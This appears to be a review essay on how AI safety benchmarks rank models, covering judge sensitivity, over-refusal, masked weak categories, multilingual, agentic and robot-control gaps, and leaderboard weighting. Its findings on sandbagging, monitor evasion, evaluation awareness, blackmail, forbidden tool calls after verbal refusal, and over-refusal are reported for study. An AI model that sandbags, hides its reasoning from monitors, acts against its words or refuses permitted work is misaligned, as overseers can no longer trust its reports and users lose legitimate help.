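Matching a benchmark's mix of harmful and harmless requests to real use doesn't solve the problem, because harmful answers and needless refusals aren't equally serious. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. Compared with P, Q gives 3.5 fewer harmful answers and refuses 277 more harmless requests. P scores much higher, 0.976 to 0.703, but Q is the better choice for anyone who thinks that one harmful answer is worse than 79 needless refusals. That weighting might be reasonable for requests about nerve agents, though it would be absurd for requests about the weather.

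Over-refusal varies a lot between real models. On XSTest, Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the harmless prompts and o3-mini refused 30%, while the other models that Wang and colleagues tested refused 15% or fewer. Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini both rank in the top four on AgentHarm, but across 17 models the correlation between AgentHarm safety and over-refusal was −0.01 after adjusting for general knowledge. This gives no sign that over-refusal explains the AgentHarm ranking, although a sample that small could miss a real effect.

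### What the judge is told

Most safety benchmarks need a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the judge is often a model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to check each claim in an answer or give an overall verdict, and in whether they described it as an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

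The judge marked six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests, using 12 different prompts. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, although its answers were the same. Rewording a prompt without changing its approach accounted for most of the variation. Across the six models, the gap between the highest and lowest rate averaged 13.4 points over all 12 prompts and 10.8 points between wordings of the same approach.

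The ranking changed much less than the rates. Kendall's tau between prompts averaged 0.89, which means that switching from one prompt to another reversed the order of fewer than one of the 15 model pairs on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. The reversals were among the middle-ranked models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually had a lower harmful rate than GLM-5 and a higher one than Kimi K2.5, but its order with GLM-5 reversed under two prompts and its order with Kimi K2.5 under one. The gap was less than two points in each reversal.

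Zhang reports that the first pair changed order between prompts in 84% of random resamples of the requests. But a resample counts towards that figure if any two of the 12 prompts produce different orders, which can easily happen when two models have nearly equal scores.

The sensitivity to wording also depends on which requests HarmBench includes. On copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the 400, the harmful rate moved by up to 39.6 points between prompts, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful, so the judge's instructions matter more there. A version of HarmBench without copyright requests would probably have given steadier rates.

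Changing the judge model as well lowered the average tau to 0.74. That experiment gave different prompts to different judges, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the judges. Zhang also had no human verdicts to compare with, so couldn't determine which of the 12 prompts was the most accurate.

### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

Another marking problem is that small models' answers are often too poor to judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 models of up to 4 billion parameters on five suites. Four test responses to unsafe requests: AirBench 2024, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests. The fifth, BBQ, tests social bias with multiple-choice questions.

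The suites ranked the models differently. For example, the small Gemma 2 model did well on AirBench, HarmBench and BBQ, but a Llama 3.2 model led on Simple Safety Tests. The evidence is a chart of ranks with no correlations between suites, so it is hard to say how much the suites disagreed overall.

The effect of ambiguous answers is clearer. For unsafe requests, the team gave a clear refusal 1 point, an ambiguous answer 0.5 and a harmful answer 0. A model that replied to every request with gibberish would therefore score 0.5 and rank above a model that refused 45% of requests and complied with the rest, which would score 0.45. If ambiguous answers counted as harmful, the order would reverse.

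Shaik and colleagues tried several such rules on 16 of the models. On HarmBench, where the GPT-4o judge marked 55% of the answers ambiguous, a model's highest and lowest ranks under these rules were 7.4 places apart on average. On Simple Safety Tests, which has short and obvious requests, 6% of the answers were ambiguous and the average gap was less than one place. With a Llama model as the judge, the average gap was 4.5 places on HarmBench and 1.2 on Simple Safety Tests.

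The SALAD-Bench results deserve less weight because some of their ambiguity comes from the team's method. The benchmark's own judge gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and a probability that the answer is unsafe. The team divided these probabilities into three bands, with different cut-offs for each model.

They suggest multiplying a model's mean score by its share of unambiguous answers, which is a severe correction. A model that refused half of the requests and gave ambiguous answers to the rest would have its mean score cut from 0.75 to 0.375, which is less than the 0.5 it would get if every ambiguous answer counted as harmful. They also recommend reporting the share of ambiguous answers separately, which seems better. Ambiguity was much lower in published AirBench results for models with 7 billion parameters or more, so this is mainly a problem for people who choose small models.

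### Do safety scores just measure capability?

A model's general capability can affect its safety score, for example when the model gives poor answers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks largely measure capability. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. The main direction of variation in their scores explained 70.8% of the variance, and the researchers used each model's position along it as its capability score. They then calculated Spearman's rho between capability and each safety score, with all safety scores oriented so that higher meant safer.

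| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
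| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the first four tests in the table correlated with capability about as strongly. More capable models tended to do worse on the last three tests.

Some of the high correlations are unsurprising. GPQA is an ordinary capability benchmark, which Ren and colleagues included because researchers had used it to study how people could supervise models more capable than they are. A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in that respect. But the score adds little to a capability ranking, and a developer can probably raise it just by training a larger model.

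How a benchmark calculates its score can matter as much as what it tests. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways on the same MMLU questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, because it also rewards a model for being right. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.201.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on R-Judge. Across 20 models, MMLU accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with specificity. The correlation with specificity had been 0.85 across their first nine models, so the result also depends on which models are included.

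They also compared capability, this time measured by MMLU and GPQA together, with three other outcomes. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and −0.44 with not blackmailing people or leaking information in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the set to about 40 models, the jailbreak correlation rose to +0.34 and the blackmail and leaking correlation weakened to −0.16, but neither change was statistically clear. The conclusion that safety scores track capability is therefore limited, because the relationship was strong for some tests and weak or negative for others.

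The signs may differ partly because capability helps a model pass some tests and fail others. A model needs knowledge to recognise a misconception and skill to carry out a harmful task with tools. AgentHarm gives full marks for safety to a model that attempts a harmful task but makes no progress, so a more capable model with the same willingness to help would look less safe.

Models of similar capability can also behave very differently. o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of the fictional scenarios, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%, although the three had nearly the same combined score on MMLU and GPQA.

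## Do overall safety results hide failures in frontier models?

Like other benchmark suites, a safety suite that averages over many kinds of harmful request can hide a weakness. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of AIR-BENCH 2024 that covers 335 risks in 43 categories. It tests 14 models with two requests for each risk, one plain and one that opens with an appeal to authority. Each request is given in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, for a total of 2,680 prompts per model. A judge model gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

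The table shows six of the 12 models that answered the prompts.

| Model | Overall | Automated decision-making | Advice in regulated industries | Weapons | Deterring people from voting and other participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
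| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.10 on automated decision-making, and six scored below 0.10 on advice in regulated industries. On requests to sow social division, every model except Mistral Large scored at least 0.94. Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek V3.2 look equally safe overall, but DeepSeek is much more likely to help with weapons, and Llama is much more likely to help keep people away from the polls.

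Grok 4.3 ranks second of the 12 models overall but has the lowest score on child sexual abuse, at 0.50. Even Mistral Large scored 0.62. The published scores suggest that this category has 24 responses per model, so the exact figure is uncertain, but most of the other models scored about 0.8.

The rankings are more consistent at the top and bottom. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first or joint first among the 12 models in 41 of the 43 categories, and Mistral Large comes last or joint last in 42. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also found, in a factor analysis of 61 model configurations, that models refuse different types of harm mainly through one shared mechanism. So an overall score carries information about refusals. But that analysis would miss a weakness that all the models share, and automated decision-making is close to being one.

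Low scores in that category and on regulated advice may be less alarming than they look. When nearly every model complies with a kind of request, it is most likely because few developers train their models to refuse it. Many users asking about health or money would also prefer a careful answer to a refusal.

### What the perfect scores mean

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 overall without refusing anything. Moderation filters in the developers' APIs blocked every prompt before it reached either model.

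Anyone who sent these prompts through those interfaces would have received no harmful answers, but the scores don't show what either model would do with a prompt that got past the filter. They also don't show whether the filters can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because Naphade and colleagues sent no harmless requests. The filters stopped even the automated-decision requests that most other models carried out, so they may well block some legitimate work too.

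Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The company warned that the model's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### A weakness that every model shared

An earlier test found an area in which all 20 models did badly. Contreras (2026) wrote ten safety policies for *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* and used Aymara AI, a tool from Contreras's own company, to generate prompts and mark the answers. The test ran in May and June 2025, and the models it covered, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, have since been replaced by newer ones.

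The average score was 73.2%, but scores averaged 95.7% on misinformation and only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The six best models all averaged more than 83%, yet none was safe on even half of the privacy and impersonation prompts. These low scores may partly reflect disagreement about the policy, since Contreras notes that developers may treat impersonation of public figures as satire.

Based on the published statistics, the area accounts for about 64% of the variance in scores and the model for about 15%, so choosing a different model would have done little for someone worried about impersonation.

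Contreras found no significant difference between any two models. But the test treated the large differences between areas as noise, even though every model faced the same ten areas. With those differences removed, a gap of about 21 points between two models would be significant. The leaders were therefore probably safer than the weakest models, but it is uncertain whether they were safer than those in the middle of the table.

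### Does the ranking change with the language?

On AIR-BENCH Live, safety scores fell unevenly when the language changed, which altered the ranking. The 12 models that answered the prompts averaged only 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53 and from fourth place to joint eighth. The 0.53 includes the English prompts, so the model's average in the other three languages must be about 0.49.

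Still, only six of the 66 pairs of models changed order, and four of those included Gemini 2.5 Flash. More pairs, 15, changed order between the English prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024 and the rewritten English prompts of AIR-BENCH Live, and Kimi K2 fell from second to seventh. AIR-BENCH Live also covers 21 new risks, so the rewriting may not be the only cause.

Earlier studies found that models were much less safe in languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili. That gap has largely closed for the strongest models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail, the benchmark behind some of the earlier results, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in these languages was within one percentage point of the rate in languages with plenty of data. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, 22 of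 the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English.

Other tests show more variation. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports only 12.8% agreement between safety verdicts on the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages. If agreement means that all 12 verdicts matched, the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Even if each language's verdict independently matched the usual one 84% of the time, all 12 would match for only about 12% of prompts.

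A change of language can also make a model too cautious. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small models in English and 11 other languages. One refused unsafe requests about as often in every language, but its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A combined safety score would not distinguish this problem from a failure to refuse unsafe requests.

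### Longer conversations

Safety scores tend to fall as a conversation continues. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median score dropped from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised in medicine dropped further, to below 4.0, so a ranking based on the first turn would have overstated their safety.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn scores for 13 models. Across 130 combinations of a model and a subject area, the scores had a Spearman's rho of 0.58. The two tests used different items, so conversation length does not explain all of the disagreement.

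The same benchmark groups its conversations by the mechanism that makes them risky. GLM-4-9B averaged 0.61 across all mechanisms but −0.85 on its two worst. Some gap is inevitable, because the two lowest of several noisy scores will be below the average. But GLM-4-9B's gap was 1.46, twice the median of 0.73, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

### From chat to action

The largest reversals appear when a model can act. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven tasks in which a hidden hazard makes a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. In one, the operator asks the robot to tip leftover liquids into a waste beaker, but one of the liquids is bleach and the beaker contains acid. The same task came in six forms, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The information that revealed the hazard was available in every form.

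In chat, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the hazardous action in 2% of episodes, less often than Claude Fable 5.2, whose rate was between 11% and 31% in all six forms. In the simulator, DeepSeek's rate was 80%, so anyone who chose between these two models for a robot based on the chat results would have picked the less safe one. Kimi K3's rate rose from 12% in chat to 80% in the simulator, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 42% to 90%. The rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never exceeded 10%.

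The study used only eleven tasks and a simulated arm. It also scored the two settings differently, with a judge model marking the chat answers and the simulator's records determining the outcomes for the arm. But this difference in scoring could hardly produce a 78-point rise, and the pooled rate for the six models rose in all eleven tasks. The models pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes, so failure to notice it isn't the main explanation.

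The two GPT models had low rates, but in the robot-control settings they left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. When a task offered a safe alternative, both GPT models still declined or asked a question 84% of the time.

Ordinary software tools can produce a similar gap. In *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), when prompts encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 requests in words but still made the forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79.3%). This figure can't rank models by safety because it is a share of refusals, and a model that never refused would score 0%. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat refusals with tool calls more directly, using 2,304 prompts, and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls.

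### The average, the worst category and the chance of one failure

Whether a failure matters depends on who is using the model. An ordinary user sends a mixture of requests, but an attacker looks for the kind that works. Suppose that a suite has ten categories, and that model R responds safely 99% of the time in nine of them and 60% of the time in the tenth, while model S responds safely 94% of the time in all ten. If p is the chance of failure on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

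chance of at least one failure in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Measure | R | S | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean safety | 95.1% | 94.0% | R |
| Safety in the worst category | 60% | 94% | S |
| At least one failure in 10 requests from random categories | 39.5% | 46.1% | R |
| At least one failure in 10 requests from the worst category | 99.4% | 46.1% | S |

The mean describes ordinary use quite well here. It is badly misleading about an attacker, who would go straight to R's tenth category.

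Small differences near a perfect score can also matter a lot. Models that respond safely 99% and 99.9% of the time are less than a point apart on a leaderboard, but over 100 attempts, the first has a 63% chance of failing at least once and the second has a 10% chance.

Tests of ordinary size can't establish such low rates. If a model fails in none of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In Alt's experiment, the operator pressured the GPT models in 1,131 episodes after they had declined, and they never gave in. If those episodes were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.27%, or up to 2,700 failures in a million such episodes. The real limit is higher, because the episodes repeat only eleven tasks.

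#### Asking the same question many times

Two models with the same average can also fail in different patterns. Suppose that on a test of 100 prompts, model U always gives a harmful answer to one prompt and never to the others, while model V has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it answers any prompt. Both give safe answers 99% of the time on average. If someone tries each prompt 100 times, U will give harmful answers to one prompt, while V will give at least one harmful answer to about 63 prompts.

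A benchmark that collects one answer per prompt can't tell U from V. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compared three answers per prompt with up to 100, using about 225 prompts based on AIR-BENCH 2024. Models that scored similarly with three answers per prompt had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two with more answers. The four models were small or fairly old. Broadwater says their ranking changed but gives no figures for the change.

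Broadwater also concludes that short tests systematically underestimate risk. They do underestimate the chance that a given prompt ever fails, but one answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate as long as the settings are the same.

Repeated attempts also compound the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe answers harmful, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 63% of prompts after 100 attempts at each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a case with 50 harmful requests and 100 attempts at each. The attack success rate was 100% under a rule that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but about 42% when people read the answers.

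#### Problems with using the minimum

Ranking models by their worst category would protect against a failure like R's, but the minimum is a noisy measure. In the 2025 test, Grok 3 ranked 13th by mean score but tied for second by lowest category score. Its lowest score was 40.9%, compared with 31.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Each of these scores is based on 22 prompts, so the difference is two answers. Adding categories also tends to lower every model's minimum, even if the models are no less safe.

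The minimum also treats all categories as equally serious. On AIR-BENCH Live, Grok 4.3's lowest score is for erotic content, at 0.03, and few people would judge a model's safety by that before looking at weapons. A better estimate of total harm would be

expected harm = Σ (number of requests × failure rate × harm per failure)

with one term for each category. A plain average of the category scores gives the same ranking only if the number of requests times the harm per failure is the same in every category. Nobody knows the harm per failure precisely, but it is surely greater for advice on nerve agents than for a plagiarised essay.

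### A separate threshold for each danger

Leaderboards have to combine scores because they have to put models in order. A developer who is deciding how to release one model doesn't need an order, so it can set a limit for each kind of risk:

average rule: the mean of the scores must reach t

threshold rule: every score sₖ must reach its own limit tₖ

Under the threshold rule, a good result in one area can't make up for a bad one in another. *DeepSight* (2026), which ranks 14 models on severe risks from advanced AI, shows why that matters. The model with the best overall score, Kimi-K2-Thinking, has the worst score on manipulation. GLM-4.5-Air comes last overall but shares first place on another dimension.

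OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra follows the threshold rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. By September it had concluded that Astra was its first model at that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

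Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, on most of the other safety results in the same overview. It was harder to jailbreak, resisted injected instructions better, and was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. These gains could have offset the cyber result in an average. But OpenAI strengthened its protections because of that one result, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

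Astra crossed the threshold but still came out on 3 September, with more safeguards. The threshold determines which problem the company has to deal with, but people have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. These two results are more informative than a combined score, because a model that is better on both stays ahead whatever the mix of unsafe and harmless requests. They don't cover the filters around the model, which can interrupt legitimate work on their own.

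Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) also assesses dangers separately, with evaluations for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and severe misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The rank reversals that affect ordinary leaderboards therefore matter much less for decisions about these dangers, but a failure can still go unnoticed within each area.

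### How a dangerous result can stay hidden

Comparisons of overall capability can hide safety failures. Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, a model it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Inferring low risk from this comparison is sensible if capabilities rise and fall together. But a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger in one dangerous area, just as the leader of a general leaderboard can rank far down in mathematics. Anthropic's separate evaluations reduce the risk of missing such a strength, as long as they cover that area.

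Overall safety results can also miss weaknesses that the chosen tests don't cover. A model that handles impersonation badly, as all 20 models did in 2025, would not cross a threshold for biological weapons or AI research because of that weakness. Refusal tests miss agents that take unauthorised actions during a harmless task, as happened in several developers' tests in 2026. The disagreement between agent-safety benchmarks suggests that a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

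#### How hard the testers try

Tests of dangerous capabilities depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to do its best. Poor elicitation makes a model look bad on an ordinary leaderboard, so its developer has every reason to fix it, but it makes the model look safe on a test of whether it can help to build a weapon.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, which suggests that the effect could be large. If a test of a dangerous capability produced the same two scores, and the danger threshold were 80%, the model would be above or below the threshold depending on the harness.

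A model could also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, which read its written reasoning. Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. The findings weaken one method of checking for sandbagging, though they don't show that Astra sandbags by choice. They also make the fall in flags for misbehaviour harder to interpret, since the monitors would raise fewer flags if the model revealed less in its reasoning.

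Pressure also affects the results of behavioural tests. In the robot-control settings, Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original hazardous instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes. When it declined, the operator insisted up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard, and Claude complied in another 54 episodes. Its unsafe rate is therefore 1% without the operator's insistence and 25% with it.

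#### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation.

How much that could distort a result depends on which transcripts are affected. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, but never in the 9% where it recognises the test. If those 9% are otherwise typical, its true rate is 1% divided by 0.91, or about 1.1%. If it would have misbehaved in all of them had it not recognised the test, its true rate is 10%. Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it, so the share of affected transcripts could be higher than 9%.

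The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In Alt's experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Some of that difference may come from the settings, because the models voiced suspicion more often in the single-answer settings than in robot control, and DeepSeek was safer in chat anyway. In one episode, DeepSeek suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour bleach into acid, and did so.

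Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested have also had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. In a third, the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

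A single score for evaluation awareness would not be enough, because it would combine several different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured awareness in six ways and found that the results were barely correlated.

#### Comparing one developer with another

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long safety reports, but readers can't use them to rank Astra against Claude Opus 5, because each company chooses its own tests, thresholds and definitions. One developer may report how often a single attack attempt succeeds, and another how often at least one of K attempts succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats these as different quantities. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the first rate is 2% and the second, with 50 independent attempts, is 64%.

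The tests also change over time. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of Astra's system card that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. A later model's scores on those versions won't be comparable with the scores OpenAI published at Astra's launch.

A model's name may not show whether a test measured the model alone or the model with added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal test on Fable 5.1 measures the model and those safeguards together, so its result doesn't apply to Mythos 5.1.

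## What should a suite report so that its ranking can be checked?

An ordinary leaderboard runs every model on the same tests, unlike developers' own safety reports, but readers still need to know how much the ranking depends on the organisers' choices. Several remedies reduce that dependence or make it visible, but each addresses a different problem and has drawbacks.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
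|---|---|---|
| Use more tasks | The order depends on a handful of tasks | More testing, and one bad result is easier to offset |
| Give duplicates less weight | One ability counts several times | Somebody has to decide which tests are duplicates |
| Learn weights from preferences | The score doesn't match what users want | Preference data on many models |
| Publish the score profile | The overall score hides a weakness | Developers can tune their models to the details |
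| Resample items and give intervals for ranks | Chance looks like a real difference | Organisers need results for every item |
| Train every model on the task first | Some models have had more practice | Testers need to be able to train the models |

### More tasks, or cleaner scores?

Organisers usually choose a small set of benchmarks and ignore the rest. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) proposes keeping every usable score and weighting each one. It puts scores from easy and hard tests on one scale, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

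They tested the effect of suite size on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, using results from 30 older model configurations. They ranked the models on some of the tasks, then measured how well that ranking agreed with the rankings on held-out tasks. They built balanced suites from tasks in several subject domains and random suites without regard to domain. This table gives the average Spearman's rho, calculated from the differences they report.

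| Tasks in the suite | Balanced | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.166 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.202 | 0.183 |
| 50 | 0.230 | 0.232 |
| All available | 0.249 | 0.249 |

With ten tasks, balancing adds 0.042 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.070). The advantage halves at 25 tasks and disappears at 50, so an organiser who can run 50 tasks gains little by balancing them.

It is also unclear whether the mix of domains is what helps. Ten tasks from a single domain did about as well as ten balanced across domains, ranging from 0.012 better for multilingual tasks to 0.022 worse for reasoning. All the correlations are low, so even the full pool is a poor predictor of how these models will rank on a new task.

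The second test used more recent models. Lin and Lin collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Replacing a suite of ten well-known benchmarks with the whole pool raised the average correlation with held-out benchmarks from 0.804 to 0.839.

Testing models with consistent settings may help about as much as adding tasks. Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks on which developers had used conflicting settings and compared the results on the same 66 held-out benchmarks.

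| Scores used | Small suite | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.743 | 0.794 |
| Without the conflicting benchmarks | 0.791 | 0.815 |

Removing the conflicts improved the small suite by 0.048, almost as much as adding the rest of the pool did (0.051). The whole pool's remaining advantage was not statistically significant after Lin and Lin corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Less weight for duplicates

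A bigger pool also contains more near-copies. To find them, Lin and Lin use a language model to turn each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, and measure the distance d between every two descriptions. The similarity of two benchmarks and the weight of benchmark i are then

similarity = exp(−d² / 2h²)

weight of i = 1 / (sum of i's similarities to all benchmarks, including itself)

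where h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. A benchmark unlike any other has a weight of 1. Five identical ones get 0.2 each, so together they count once. Two with a similarity of 0.5 get 1/1.5, or 0.67 each.

The method reduces how much exact copies of a benchmark change the ranking. When Lin and Lin listed a benchmark four extra times, models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under the new ones. But when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, the new weights did slightly worse, with an average movement of 0.76 places compared with 0.68 under equal weights. The five listings share one unit of weight, so if a model has a score on only one of them, the benchmark counts for only a fifth of a unit in that model's result. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks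 it has taken, cut the movement to 0.15 places.

The new weights didn't clearly improve predictions of held-out rankings. Similar descriptions are also a poor sign of shared ability. After removing the effect of general ability, Lin and Lin found no clear link between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how closely their scores correlated. Overlapping tests such as BBH and MMLU-Pro could therefore still count twice if their descriptions differ. Effective dimensionality, which is calculated from scores, can detect this overlap. Description-based weights protect well against repeated listings but only weakly against tests that overlap in what they measure.

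### Whose preferences should set the weights?

Equal weights are easy to understand, but there is no reason to expect them to match what users value. BenchAlign, a method from Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, learns a weight for every question from a ranking of models by preference. A model's score s is the weighted sum of its results on the questions. For each pair of models, the penalty during training is

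penalty = log(1 + exp(−(s of the preferred model − s of the other)))

The penalty is 0.69 when the two models tie and approaches zero as the preferred model's lead grows. Training adjusts the weights to make the total penalty small.

The study used Open LLM Leaderboard results to learn the weights from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and then rank the larger ones. The table shows what share of the larger-model pairs each method put in the preferred order.

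| Preference, and the program that judged it | Unweighted | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 60.5% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 47.7% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 61.8% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| Honesty, DPA | 60.9% | 67.5% | 76.3% |

Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the improvement is large. But the preferences came from reward models, programs trained to predict a rater's verdict, rather than from users comparing the models. The reward models scored answers to the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions. They were trained on human ratings of helpfulness and GPT-4's ratings of honesty, so "honesty" here means roughly what GPT-4 would have called honest in those answers.

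The learned weights reproduce the raters' preferences, including bad ones. If raters prefer long answers, the questions that long-winded models get right will gain weight. The two helpfulness judges also disagree, since the same unweighted ranking matches one on 60.5% of pairs and the other on 47.7%. The formula also allows negative weights, so a correct answer could lower a model's score, which would be hard to defend on a public leaderboard.

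The method works best with about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues found no way to identify them in advance. They also concede that the method needs a reliable preference ranking, and that anyone who has one may not need a new benchmark. The method makes most sense for an organisation that has gathered preferences on older models and wants to rank new ones. The organisers of a public leaderboard should at least name the raters and show the equal-weight ranking next to the learned one.

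### Why does publishing detailed results have a cost?

Publishing score profiles is the most direct remedy for masking, but it also tells developers more about the test set. If developers keep using the same items to choose between models, some of the improvement will be luck that doesn't carry over to new items. This can happen even if the questions are kept private.

When a suite has one overall score, its organisers can protect it by announcing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the current best, so most submissions reveal nothing. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when users can weight several criteria as they like, because many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting.

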